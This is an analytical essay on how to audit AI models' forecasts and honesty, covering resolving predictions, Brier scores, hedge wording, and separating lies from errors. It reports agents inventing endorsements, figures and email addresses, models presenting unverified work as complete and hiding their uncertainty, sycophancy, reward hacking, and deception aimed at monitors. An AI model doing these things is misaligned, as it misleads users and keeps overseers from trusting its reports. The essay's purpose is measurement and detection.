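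Outcomes are hardest to verify when nothing happened. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list within a certain period. The Gemini agents found no search results about it and got the answer wrong, because answering it requires searching the list itself. A lack of reports would have been good evidence that the US had not attacked Greenland, since an attack would be widely covered. A small fund's decision to delay its awards could go unreported, so a lack of search results would be weak evidence that there was no delay.

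Even a small error rate in the resolver distorts the score of confident predictions. Suppose that claims the model calls "almost certain" come true 95% of the time, and that the resolver reverses 5% of verdicts at random. The measured rate would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, and a well-calibrated model would look overconfident. A person could check the verdicts by hand, but the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, so checking a thousand predictions would take over 200 hours.

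### Forecasts that don't fit the form

Many predictions have no deadline. If the assistant writes that the fund "will raise its ceiling again", events can prove it right but never wrong, so the auditor has to supply a date. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never happens within three months. The assistant's prediction would therefore probably be scored wrong with a three-month deadline, but very unlikely to be with a ten-year one. A fair deadline fits the user's purpose, such as a year for someone planning next year's application. The auditor should report these claims separately because even a fair deadline is a guess.

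Advice often contains a conditional forecast, such as "if you ask for less than $5,000, you'll probably get it". *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows conditional questions to resolve to "None" when the condition isn't met, and an auditor can likewise drop the claim if the user asks for $5,000 or more. "Adding a budget will improve your chances" is harder to score because it compares two futures, and the user lives through only one. The auditor could check it as a general claim about applications with and without budgets, but this user's result would provide very little evidence.

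Some forecasts change what happens. If the assistant writes "you won't get this one", the user may believe it and not apply, which makes the prediction come true. If it writes "you'll miss the deadline at this pace", the user may speed up and make the forecast false, although it was good advice. The auditor can solve this problem by reading the first claim as "if you apply" and the second as "if you carry on at this pace". Each claim is then void if the user didn't meet its condition, so the auditor needs to know what the user did next.

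Often only the user knows the outcome, as with the March claim, and it appears in the transcript only if the user comes back and mentions it. Users who return with news probably differ from those who don't, since they may be delighted or want help with an appeal. Sometimes the auditor can use a public record instead. If the fund publishes the date it notified all applicants, the auditor can check the claim without seeing private correspondence.

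### Claims still open when the audit ends

Any audit has to stop while some predictions are still open, and scoring only the ones settled by then can badly distort the result.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions on the same day, each saying that some event will happen within two years. Sixty of the events will happen, spread evenly over that time. After one year, 30 have happened. None of the other 70 predictions can be scored as wrong yet, because their deadlines are a year away. An auditor who scores only the settled predictions finds that 30 out of 30 were right, when the true figure is 60%. For predictions that something won't happen, such as "the fund won't close within two years", the bias is reversed, because only the wrong ones can be settled before the deadline.

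The remedy is to select claims by deadline. Paleka and colleagues used only questions that were due and resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024. This excludes questions with distant deadlines that resolved early. But it also excludes a question due in July that was resolved in April, so an auditor would do better to include every claim due in the period, regardless of when it was resolved.

This rule leaves distant predictions unscored, sometimes for decades. Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and he could not score all of those answers until 2022. A few questions about nuclear war run until 2097.

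An auditor can make a rough early check with a formula that Tetlock and colleagues use for risks that build up over time. If an event has probability f each year, independently of other years, its probability over T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If "likely within ten years" means a 70% chance, then f, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't already, is about 11%, and the chance that it happens in the first two years is about 21%. If a model has made 100 such claims and only five have come true after two years, something is probably wrong. But the formula assumes the same risk every year, which doesn't fit events that happen on particular dates, such as elections and court rulings.

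Another approach is to check whether forecasts are consistent with each other, such as whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind and found that forecasters that broke them less often also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules. An auditor might similarly find that the model told one user the fund will probably raise its ceiling this year and told another that it probably won't. However, the researchers also found that making a forecaster more consistent did not make it more accurate, so checking consistency is a poor substitute for comparing forecasts with what happened.

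### The record of scoring pundits

People have been scoring human experts this way for decades. Tetlock's best-known study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost 20 years. According to Jason Collins's blog, participants gave each of three possible outcomes to a political or economic question a rating from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to sum to 10. A review on the Iowa City Public Library's page for *Superforecasting* counts 82,361 predictions by 284 experts and reports that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened. *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, in Reason, reports that optimists gave an average of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

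Tetlock and colleagues reject the famous line, repeated by Reason, that a dart-throwing chimpanzee would have beaten most of the experts. They write that the study did not show that experts do no better than chimps, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts did struggle to beat specialists from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation from past rates on matters such as changes of leader.

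Tetlock's experts answered set questions with numbers, so his study was closer to a prompted test than to an audit. A 2011 study by students at Hamilton College in New York was more like an audit, because it used predictions that pundits had already published. The students examined 472 predictions made between September 2007 and December 2008 by 26 columnists, politicians and other television guests, according to the summary quoted on Josh Blackman's blog in *Study* (2011). They scored each person by how many predictions they made, how many were right or wrong, and how many were hedged, according to Sources and Methods in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?* (2011). Paul Krugman of *The New York Times* scored highest.

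Hamilton College's announcement, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, says that a coin flip would be as accurate as most of the pundits. The data can't quite support that, because the students had only about 18 predictions per person. A coin would get 13 or more of 18 right about 5% of the time, so someone who is right on two predictions in three could easily fail to do significantly better than a coin. Even so, six of the 26 pundits did. A coin is also an odd standard, because pundits who predict that safe incumbents will win can beat it more easily than pundits who predict upsets.

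A model, like a columnist, chooses what to predict, so it could score well in an audit by making easy predictions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) deals with the same problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where users pick their questions, by comparing each forecast with others on the same question. Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by setting the questions. In one that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer would be a probability between 10% and 90% (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Ordinary conversations surely contain many easier predictions, such as "the office will probably be closed on Christmas Day".

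### Reading a number from a word

Models usually express confidence in their predictions with words such as "probably" rather than numbers. Researchers have asked people many times what probability such words convey. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the median probabilities people gave in one survey and how much their answers varied.

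| Wording | Median reading | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | ± 11 |
| Highly likely | 90% | ± 8 |
| We believe | 75% | ± 15 |
| Likely | 70% | ± 11 |
| Probably | 70% | ± 13 |
| About even | 50% | ± 5 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ± 15 |

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest recent table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by combining several older studies. It gives values for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. When a sentence contains more than one hedge, they average the values, because earlier experiments suggest that listeners do too.

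Assigning a single probability to a hedged sentence hides a lot of disagreement. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or 70%. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and dropped those too far from the mean, which left 12,762. This removed careless answers, but probably also some honest disagreement.

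Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked readers for a range instead. For English sentences that ranged from very doubtful to confident, the average reader gave a range 23 points wide. The researchers repeated this in six other languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to doubtful wording than the others, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to confident wording. An auditor who translates claims into English before reading the hedges would miss these differences.

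Graders don't interpret hedges quite as people do either. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but usually assigned them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is a poor summary for that word, since some people read it as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

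Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models gave the same hedge a higher probability when they believed the statement it qualified. A grader that knows a prediction came true might therefore read its "likely" as stronger. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a panel of models, gives them examples rated by people, and tells them to judge only the wording. Hiding the content and showing the grader only "X will likely happen by Y" would be safer still.

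Not every hedge expresses confidence. In "decisions usually take six weeks", "usually" is part of the claim. "I think you should apply early" may just be polite. "The fund may ask for references" is compatible with almost any outcome, so there is little point in scoring it.

### The Brier score and the calibration curve

Once each claim has a probability and an outcome, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between them:

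Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Always giving 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. The score is *proper*, meaning forecasters get their best average score by giving the probability they actually believe.

Suppose a model marks ten claims as "likely", and five come true. If the auditor reads "likely" as 70%, each true claim has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and each false one has 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.29. If the auditor reads it as 60%, the average is 0.26. Both are worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every claim.

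The choice between 60% and 70% changes the score by 0.03 without any change in the model. Some real differences in skill are about that large. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked four Claude models from 2025 for numerical probabilities on questions from a betting market, without letting them search. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall rate of yes answers scored about 0.216, so the models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033.

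A calibration curve shows at which confidence levels a model's stated probabilities are wrong. The auditor groups claims by stated probability and plots the share of each group that came true against that probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The ten "likely" claims give a point at 70% across and 50% up, below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. But ten claims are very weak evidence. Even if 70% of the model's "likely" claims come true in the long run, five or fewer would come true in about 15% of samples of ten.

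The Brier score can be split into three parts. With K groups, where group k has nₖ claims, a stated probability fₖ and a share oₖ that came true, and where ō is the share of all claims that came true:

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

- **Reliability**, the first term, is the gap between stated probabilities and what happened. Lower is better.
- **Resolution**, the second, is how far the groups differ from one another in how often they come true. Higher is better. (This has nothing to do with resolving a claim, and Bosse and colleagues call it refinement.)
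- **Uncertainty**, the third, depends only on how often the events happened. It is largest when half of them did.

We can add ten claims that the model called "almost certain", which we read as 95%. Nine of these came true, bringing the total to 14 of 20, so ō is 0.7.

| | "Likely" | "Almost certain" | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as | 70% | 95% | |
| Came true | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
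| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.093 | 0.191 |

The reliability is 0.021, the resolution 0.040 and the uncertainty 0.210, so the score is 0.021 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.191. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.210. The model does slightly better because its wording separates claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

Resolution is especially useful in an audit because it doesn't depend on what "likely" means. If the auditor groups claims by wording, resolution uses only the share of each group that came true, so it is the same whether "likely" stands for 60% or 80%. Disagreement about what the words mean affects only the reliability term. An auditor can therefore publish the resolution and the share of claims that came true for each wording, and let readers apply their own interpretation of "likely".

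Good calibration alone does not guarantee a good overall score. Bosse and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with a reliability of 0.015 against 0.018 (lower is better). But it scored worse overall because its resolution was 0.067 against 0.076 (higher is better).

The uncertainty term can make comparisons unfair, because a model whose users ask about near-certain outcomes will have a low Brier score without any skill. Li and colleagues correct for this by comparing each model with the constant forecast for the same set of questions, and an audit should do the same.

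### Whether models' hedges track their accuracy

The scores in the previous examples came mostly from models that researchers had asked for a number. An audit of ordinary conversations depends instead on whether models' unprompted hedges carry any information about how likely their claims are to be correct.

Tao and colleagues tested this by asking each model the same short factual questions under two prompts, one with no instruction about confidence and one with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer was worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 if the wording is useless and 1 if it separates right from wrong perfectly. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia questions.

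| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The first column is closer to ordinary use, since few people tell an assistant to hedge. GPT-5's wording there was no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 evidently could have signalled its doubts much better than it did. These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the signal comes from refusals rather than hedges. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

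Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether a hedge reflects the same level of confidence each time a model uses it. They estimated a model's inner confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers contradicted each other. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, a hedge's meaning stayed roughly the same within one kind of task but shifted between kinds. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting inner confidence from wording was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. A "probably" about medicine may therefore deserve more or less trust than one about film trivia, so an auditor should report the results by subject.

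Duan and colleagues adjust the number attached to each expression until it best fits how often the model's answers are right, instead of relying on human readings. This is a good way to decide how far to trust a particular model's "likely", but it can't be used to judge whether the model is calibrated, because it defines the word by the model's own record. If a model's "almost certain" claims were true half the time, the method would set "almost certain" to 50% and rate the model as perfectly calibrated, even though its users would still take the words to mean 95%.

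None of these experiments used predictions from ordinary conversations, so it remains unclear how often a model is right when it tells a user that something, such as a grant application, is "likely" to succeed.

### Plain statements

Most factual claims come with no hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research finding that models hedge little because they favour decisiveness and helpfulness over expressing doubt. An unhedged claim such as "The fund began in 2019" still conveys confidence, because a listener assumes that a speaker with doubts would have mentioned them.

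An auditor can score such claims like predictions, using the fact-checker's verdict as the outcome, but it is hard to choose what probability a plain statement expresses. If it means 100%, each true claim scores 0 and each false one scores 1, so the Brier score is the share of claims that are false. If 4.5% of a model's plain statements are false, which is the rate OpenAI reported for all of gpt-5-thinking's claims, the Brier score is 0.045. If a plain statement means 95%, the score is 0.043, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated because 95.5% of its claims are true. At o3's rate of 12.7%, the model would look overconfident under either assumption.

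The choice matters far more with the logarithmic score, another proper score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. One false claim at 100% makes that score infinitely bad, however many other claims are true. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by keeping every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. With thousands of plain statements, the choice of limit would largely determine the result, which is a good reason to prefer the Brier score here.

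The purpose of a text also affects how much an auditor can infer from a missing hedge. A cover letter full of "probably" would be a bad one, so a model drafting one will leave out hedges even where it has doubts. (Whether it was concealing those doubts is a question about honesty.) It makes sense to score such drafts separately from advice the model gives in its own voice.

Plain statements are most informative when compared with hedged ones. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as an expression of confidence, and found that it accounted for much of the consistency in how models ranked their expressions across tasks. When they left it out, Gemini 2.5 Flash's consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Much of the usable signal may therefore lie in whether the model hedged at all. If 95% of a model's plain claims are true but only 70% of its hedged ones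 are, a user can learn from a hedge that a claim is less likely to be true. The user would learn almost nothing from it if 94% of the hedged claims were true.

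## Telling dishonesty from error

If a fact-checker finds that the Alder Fund began in 2017 but the assistant wrote 2019, auditors can count an error, but not necessarily a dishonest claim. The model could have written the same sentence because it was mistaken, because it was agreeing with the user, or because it guessed a plausible year without saying it was a guess.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model knows it is false. It is easy to check whether a statement is false, but hard to check whether the model knows it. The researchers test for this knowledge by asking the model the same question in a neutral setting (a later section covers such methods). An auditor who doesn't question the model has to look for evidence in the transcripts, and that evidence helps only if a dishonest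 model would produce it more often than a mistaken one.

### Reports of the model's own actions

The claim "I've checked the fund's page" is the easiest one in the grant example to judge, because the tool calls record what the model did.

| What the tool calls show | Verdict on "I've checked the fund's page" |
|---|---|
| No page opened | False |
| An attempt to open the page, which returned an error | False |
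| The page opened, and it gives $10,000 | True |
| The page opened, and it gives $15,000 | True, but the reply misreports the ceiling |

A false report of an action is dishonest by the definition in the first section, so the auditor doesn't need to determine what the model believes. Whether the model could have reported the action correctly depends on the text available to it when it wrote the reply. In a short conversation, that text normally includes all the tool calls, so the model had the information it needed.

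In long agent runs, however, software often replaces older text with a summary. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes the AI Village, where AI agents pursue open-ended goals. One of them, o3, got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and made up a placeholder name and password. Tekofsky suspects that when o3's notes are later compressed, they no longer show that such details were made up. If o3 then reported the account as real, the report would be false but could well be an honest mistake. An auditor should therefore save the text the model received at each step as well as the full log.

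A log can also make a false report look true. The calculator trick, for example, leaves a browser call in the log, so the auditor has to check what the call was for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a harder case from the company's internal coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that its script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it from the integral. An auditor who only checked that a script existed would have accepted the claim.

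Some reports are false no matter what the log contains. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years", and o3 insisted that it had a phone. OpenAI tracks claims of real-world experience like these, as well as promises to keep working in the background when the model cannot do so. Other reports describe things that leave no trace in the tool calls. If the assistant writes "I weighed several funds before suggesting this one", only its chain of thought could support the claim.

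### The chain of thought

The chain of thought can show what the model represented as true before it answered. If the reasoning gives 2017 as the year the fund began but includes a statement that the user would prefer 2019, and the reply gives 2019, the auditor has much better evidence of dishonesty than the wrong year alone would provide.

OpenAI's monitor for the GPT-5 card looked for this kind of evidence. On a separate internal test set, 81% of its flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). Precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI did not report the rate in its test set. If deception is rarer in real traffic, more than 19% of the flags there could be false alarms. The next section shows how to correct for such mistakes.

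OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, adds rates for two later models.

| Model | Responses flagged as deceptive | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% | Representative of production |
| gpt-5-thinking | 2.1% | Representative of production |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | Trials with real users before a release |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | Trials with real users before a release |

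OpenAI does not explain why GPT-5.1's rate was so high. The calculator trick first appeared with that model and may account for part of it.

These rates include behavior other than lying. The flags cover false reports about tools, invented facts and citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and claims to be working in the background. They also cover reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require. In one category, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 because it more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite. Leaving out a required citation may be disobedience, but it isn't a false statement.

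Even with this broad definition, most factual errors seem to go unflagged. OpenAI found at least one major error in 22.0% of o3's responses. Even if every response flagged for deception also contained a major error, the flags would cover only 22% of the responses with major errors (4.8 / 22.0). For gpt-5-thinking, they would cover at most 44% (2.1 / 4.8). The comparison is rough because the two exercises may have used different conversations and the monitor misses some deception. But it suggests that an auditor who treated every major error as a lie would usually be wrong.

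OpenAI's later system cards don't continue the series. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) switched to replayed conversations and reported each type of deception separately, adding the calculator trick and unnecessary requests for confirmation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports higher rates than GPT-5.4's for some types and lower rates for others. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its removal of identifying details caused some false alarms. Presumably, if the software deletes a name or figure from the user's message, a reply that mentions it looks invented. Anyone who audits anonymised transcripts could run into the same problem.

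For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty than in GPT-5.5 and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work. Both changes passed a statistical test, but about one in ten unchanged categories would pass it by chance. The absolute rates are also hard to compare between documents. The five honesty behaviours that Williams and colleagues measured add up to at most 0.84% of GPT-5.2's replies, about half the 1.6% in the earlier card. The categories, graders and traffic all differed, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

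A reply can be dishonest even when the model's reasoning looks innocent. In OpenAI's tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. Such a reply is dishonest in the sense used here because it contradicts what the model had just written, even though the model stated no plan to deceive. OpenAI found a similar mismatch in tests of whether GPT-5.2 would deliberately underperform. The model clearly stated in its reasoning that it should not use a certain hint, yet it was more likely to pick a wrong answer when it had the hint. An auditor should therefore read the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer together.

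Evidence from a model's reasoning may also get weaker. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Concealed uncertainty

Suppose the model writes "probably 2019, but I'm not sure" in its reasoning, then tells the user "The fund began in 2019". It has concealed its uncertainty, but the error rate won't include this if the date is correct.

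An outside auditor usually sees only the reply, which looks the same whether the model was sure or not. This explains why hiding the chain of thought from the grader roughly tripled Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty but barely raised their average error. The grader could still check reports about tools against the tool calls, but it could no longer compare the reply with the chain of thought to find doubts the model had left out.

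Williams and colleagues ran the same comparison on three of the five models and found that the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, which could be due to chance. These averages are encouraging for outsiders who want to estimate how common misbehaviour is, but they are weaker evidence that the grader flagged the right replies, since misses and false alarms can cancel out.

The grader also has to read the whole reply. A cover letter that gives the founding date without a hedge doesn't conceal anything if the assistant adds a note below it asking the user to check the date.

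### Different answers to different users

If the assistant tells one user that the Alder Fund began in 2019 and another that it began in 2017, the auditor can tell without any outside source that at least one answer is false. But models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers 2019 in 80% of conversations and 2017 in the other 20%, regardless of who is asking. Two users picked at random will get different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). These conflicting answers are a sign that the model is unsure, but they don't show that it tailors its answers to the user.

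It is more informative to look at who gets which answer. In this invented example, the answer clearly depends on what the user wrote:

| | Told 2019 | Told 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users who had written that the fund began in 2019 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 users who had not mentioned a year | 30 | 70 |

Even this has an innocent explanation. A user who mentions 2019 may have the fund's brochure, so the model could reasonably treat the message as evidence. The case for dishonesty is stronger when the difference between users is irrelevant to the facts. If the model tells applicants that the fund accepts most applications but tells donors that the fund is highly selective, it has adjusted its answer to the audience.

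Hopkins and colleagues caution that a contradiction between contexts isn't necessarily a lie, because the context may change what the model believes. In their example, a model playing a company's media representative blames a drug recall on a packaging defect when the actual concern was contamination. The model may hold different beliefs in that role. Their experiments had far cleaner evidence than an auditor would have. They asked models questions neutrally and under pressure, looked for conflicting answers, and had GPT-5 review each apparent lie with all the relevant information. This review changed about 25% of the labels.

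Comparisons between real users would also have to account for the date, the model version, the instructions from the company running the product, and whether the model could search the web. Few topics would have enough matching conversations. The tax-free allowance might, but a small grant fund almost certainly wouldn't.

### Errors that favour one side

Errors that come only from carelessness should go in both directions. Suppose an auditor finds 20 errors in what the assistant told applicants about their chances, and 15 of them were too optimistic. If each error were independent and equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would be too optimistic only about 2% of the time. So something is probably biasing the errors toward optimism.

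Errors that lean in one direction could have a mundane cause. If funds tend to raise their ceilings, a model with old information will nearly always quote figures that are too low. Its training text may also contain more articles by successful applicants than by unsuccessful ones, which would make it too optimistic about everyone's chances. A better test is whether the direction changes with the interests of the listener or of the company that runs the model, since outdated information should affect answers to applicants and donors alike.

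Models sometimes try to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy, and a developer can measure this in real traffic. OpenAI graded a random sample of responses from early trials of gpt-5-main, the GPT-5 model that answers without long reasoning. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are useful evidence about ordinary conversations, but they don't measure how often the model makes dishonest claims, because a reply can flatter someone without saying anything false. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the graders used in training and in this measurement were similar, the measured drop in sycophancy may be larger than the real one.

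Random variation can look like sycophancy too. Hopkins and colleagues at first counted a model as sycophantic whenever it switched to an answer the user had hinted at, but then noticed that hints sometimes changed answers at random, in either direction. Suppose hints lead a model to switch to the user's view in 12 conversations and away from it in nine. Only the difference of three suggests sycophancy, and it is small enough to be chance.

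The chain of thought doesn't always show whether the user's view influenced the answer. In OpenAI's tests with patients who proposed their own diagnosis, GPT-5.5 often mentioned the diagnosis in its reasoning but then presented its conclusion as drawn independently from the clinical evidence. The conclusion may have been independent, or the patient's suggestion may have determined it.

### What agents wrote in the AI Village

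Tekofsky's study is useful here because the agents made many unprompted false claims, most of which helped their cause. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which the agents had built after being told to reduce global poverty. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it turned the tool down in two messages. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". As the agents repeated the claim, they added to it, writing that Heifer found the tool valuable, that it had tested the loading speed (o3 had done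 this), and eventually that it was deploying the tool around the world.

The agents then promoted a puzzle game and made false claims that no misread refusal could explain. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed it, and Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using it in class. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and player numbers. Tekofsky gives examples of invented endorsements and usage figures but does not count them, so we can't tell from the study how common each type was.

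Opus 4.1's notes, which were part of every prompt it received, contained both the truth, that Heifer had refused, and Sonnet 4.5's contradictory claim of social proof, which Opus had no particular reason to distrust. Confusion could explain the first exaggerations, but hardly the claim of worldwide deployment. The usage figures are harder to excuse because they had no source. The only reasoning given for them was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This shows what the figures were for, but a model could also produce them simply because promotional emails usually contain such figures.

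The AI Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, but Tekofsky found no case where an agent stated in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then lied. An auditor who required a stated intention would therefore have found no lies there, even though the agents sent charities a series of false endorsements.

The study is weaker as a comparison of companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, and Tekofsky calls it the most honest agent so far. But in the puzzle-game emails, the Claude models generally started drifting from the facts only after five to ten messages, so Gemini may have stopped too early to do the same. GPT-5 also sent only seven emails, yet it invented endorsements. All the agents worked with little supervision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read it before sending it.

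### Whether a model can lie

Tekofsky declines to call these falsehoods lies, because nobody knows what the models intended. Evans and colleagues would call them lies regardless of intent. OpenAI defines deception as a mismatch between a model's reply and its reasoning or actions. The choice of definition affects how bad a model sounds, so an auditor should state which one the audit uses.

The case for speaking of lies is that some models behave much as a human liar would. They give the right answer when asked neutrally, give a wrong one under pressure, and stick to it when challenged. It would also be odd to use another word when a model writes in its reasoning that it will lie and then does. Tekofsky mentions experiments in which this happened, though it was apparently rare in their results.

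A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which the starred option was always correct, then put the star next to a wrong option. Some models chose the starred option and justified it with arguments about the subject, never mentioning the star. If the process that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, the model was concealing nothing, even though its answer looks like a cover-up. Other false answers may be reflexes. Hopkins and colleagues borrow the example of a stick insect, which misleads observers without planning to.

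Much of the evidence is useful even if models have no intentions and so cannot lie. An agent that claims to have run a search that isn't in its log has made a false report. A reply that leaves out a doubt expressed in the model's reasoning misleads the user about how far to trust the answer. If a model's errors lean towards what users want to hear, users have reason to distrust its good news.

Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A reflexive falsehood should recur at a similar rate in similar conversations, so a random sample shows roughly how often it happens. But a model that deceives strategically might behave well wherever it expects someone to check, so the conversations an auditor can see could be its most honest ones.

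## Computing an error rate

Once the grader has judged every claim, the auditor has to compute an error rate, and the same verdicts can produce very different rates. OpenAI's published production figures for GPT-5 and its predecessors, for example, count errors in two ways. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
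|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% and 4.8% look like nearly the same result, but they measure different things. Its responses contain about 7.5 claims each (7.2 / 0.955). If every claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the share of responses with at least one error would be:

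1 − (1 − 0.045)^7.5 ≈ 29%

That is six times the published 4.8%, mainly because the response figure counts only major errors, while the claim figure also counts minor ones. Errors also cluster, so some responses contain several and others none. Given the published figures, anywhere from 4.8% to 34% of gpt-5-thinking's responses could contain an error of any kind. The share would be 34% if no response contained more than one wrong claim.

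### Per claim or per response

A model can easily lower its error rate per claim by adding true but trivial claims, without making fewer mistakes. If gpt-5-thinking doubled the number of claims in its replies this way, its rate would fall from 4.5% to about 2.3%.

A rate per response has the opposite problem, because it penalises a model for writing more. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. (Taken literally, the 23% would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims in this test were correct. OpenAI may have meant that there were 23% fewer false claims, which would fit with replies containing roughly a quarter more claims.)

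Padding a response does not reduce the number of wrong claims in it. The number of wrong claims per response fell from 1.12 for o3 to 0.34 for gpt-5-thinking, so the improvement did not come from padding. An auditor should publish this rate alongside the other two.

The auditor also has to choose how to average. Suppose nine replies contain two true claims each, and a tenth is a long report with 82 claims, ten of them wrong. Pooling all 100 claims gives an error rate of 10%. Calculating a rate for each reply and averaging the ten rates gives 1.2%. Pooling is better for estimating how many false claims a model makes, but a few long reports can dominate the result.

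### The figures since GPT-5

In December 2025, OpenAI again measured both rates for GPT-5.2, on prompts representative of production. It concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events. Aigazine, a news site, gives these overall figures:

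| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

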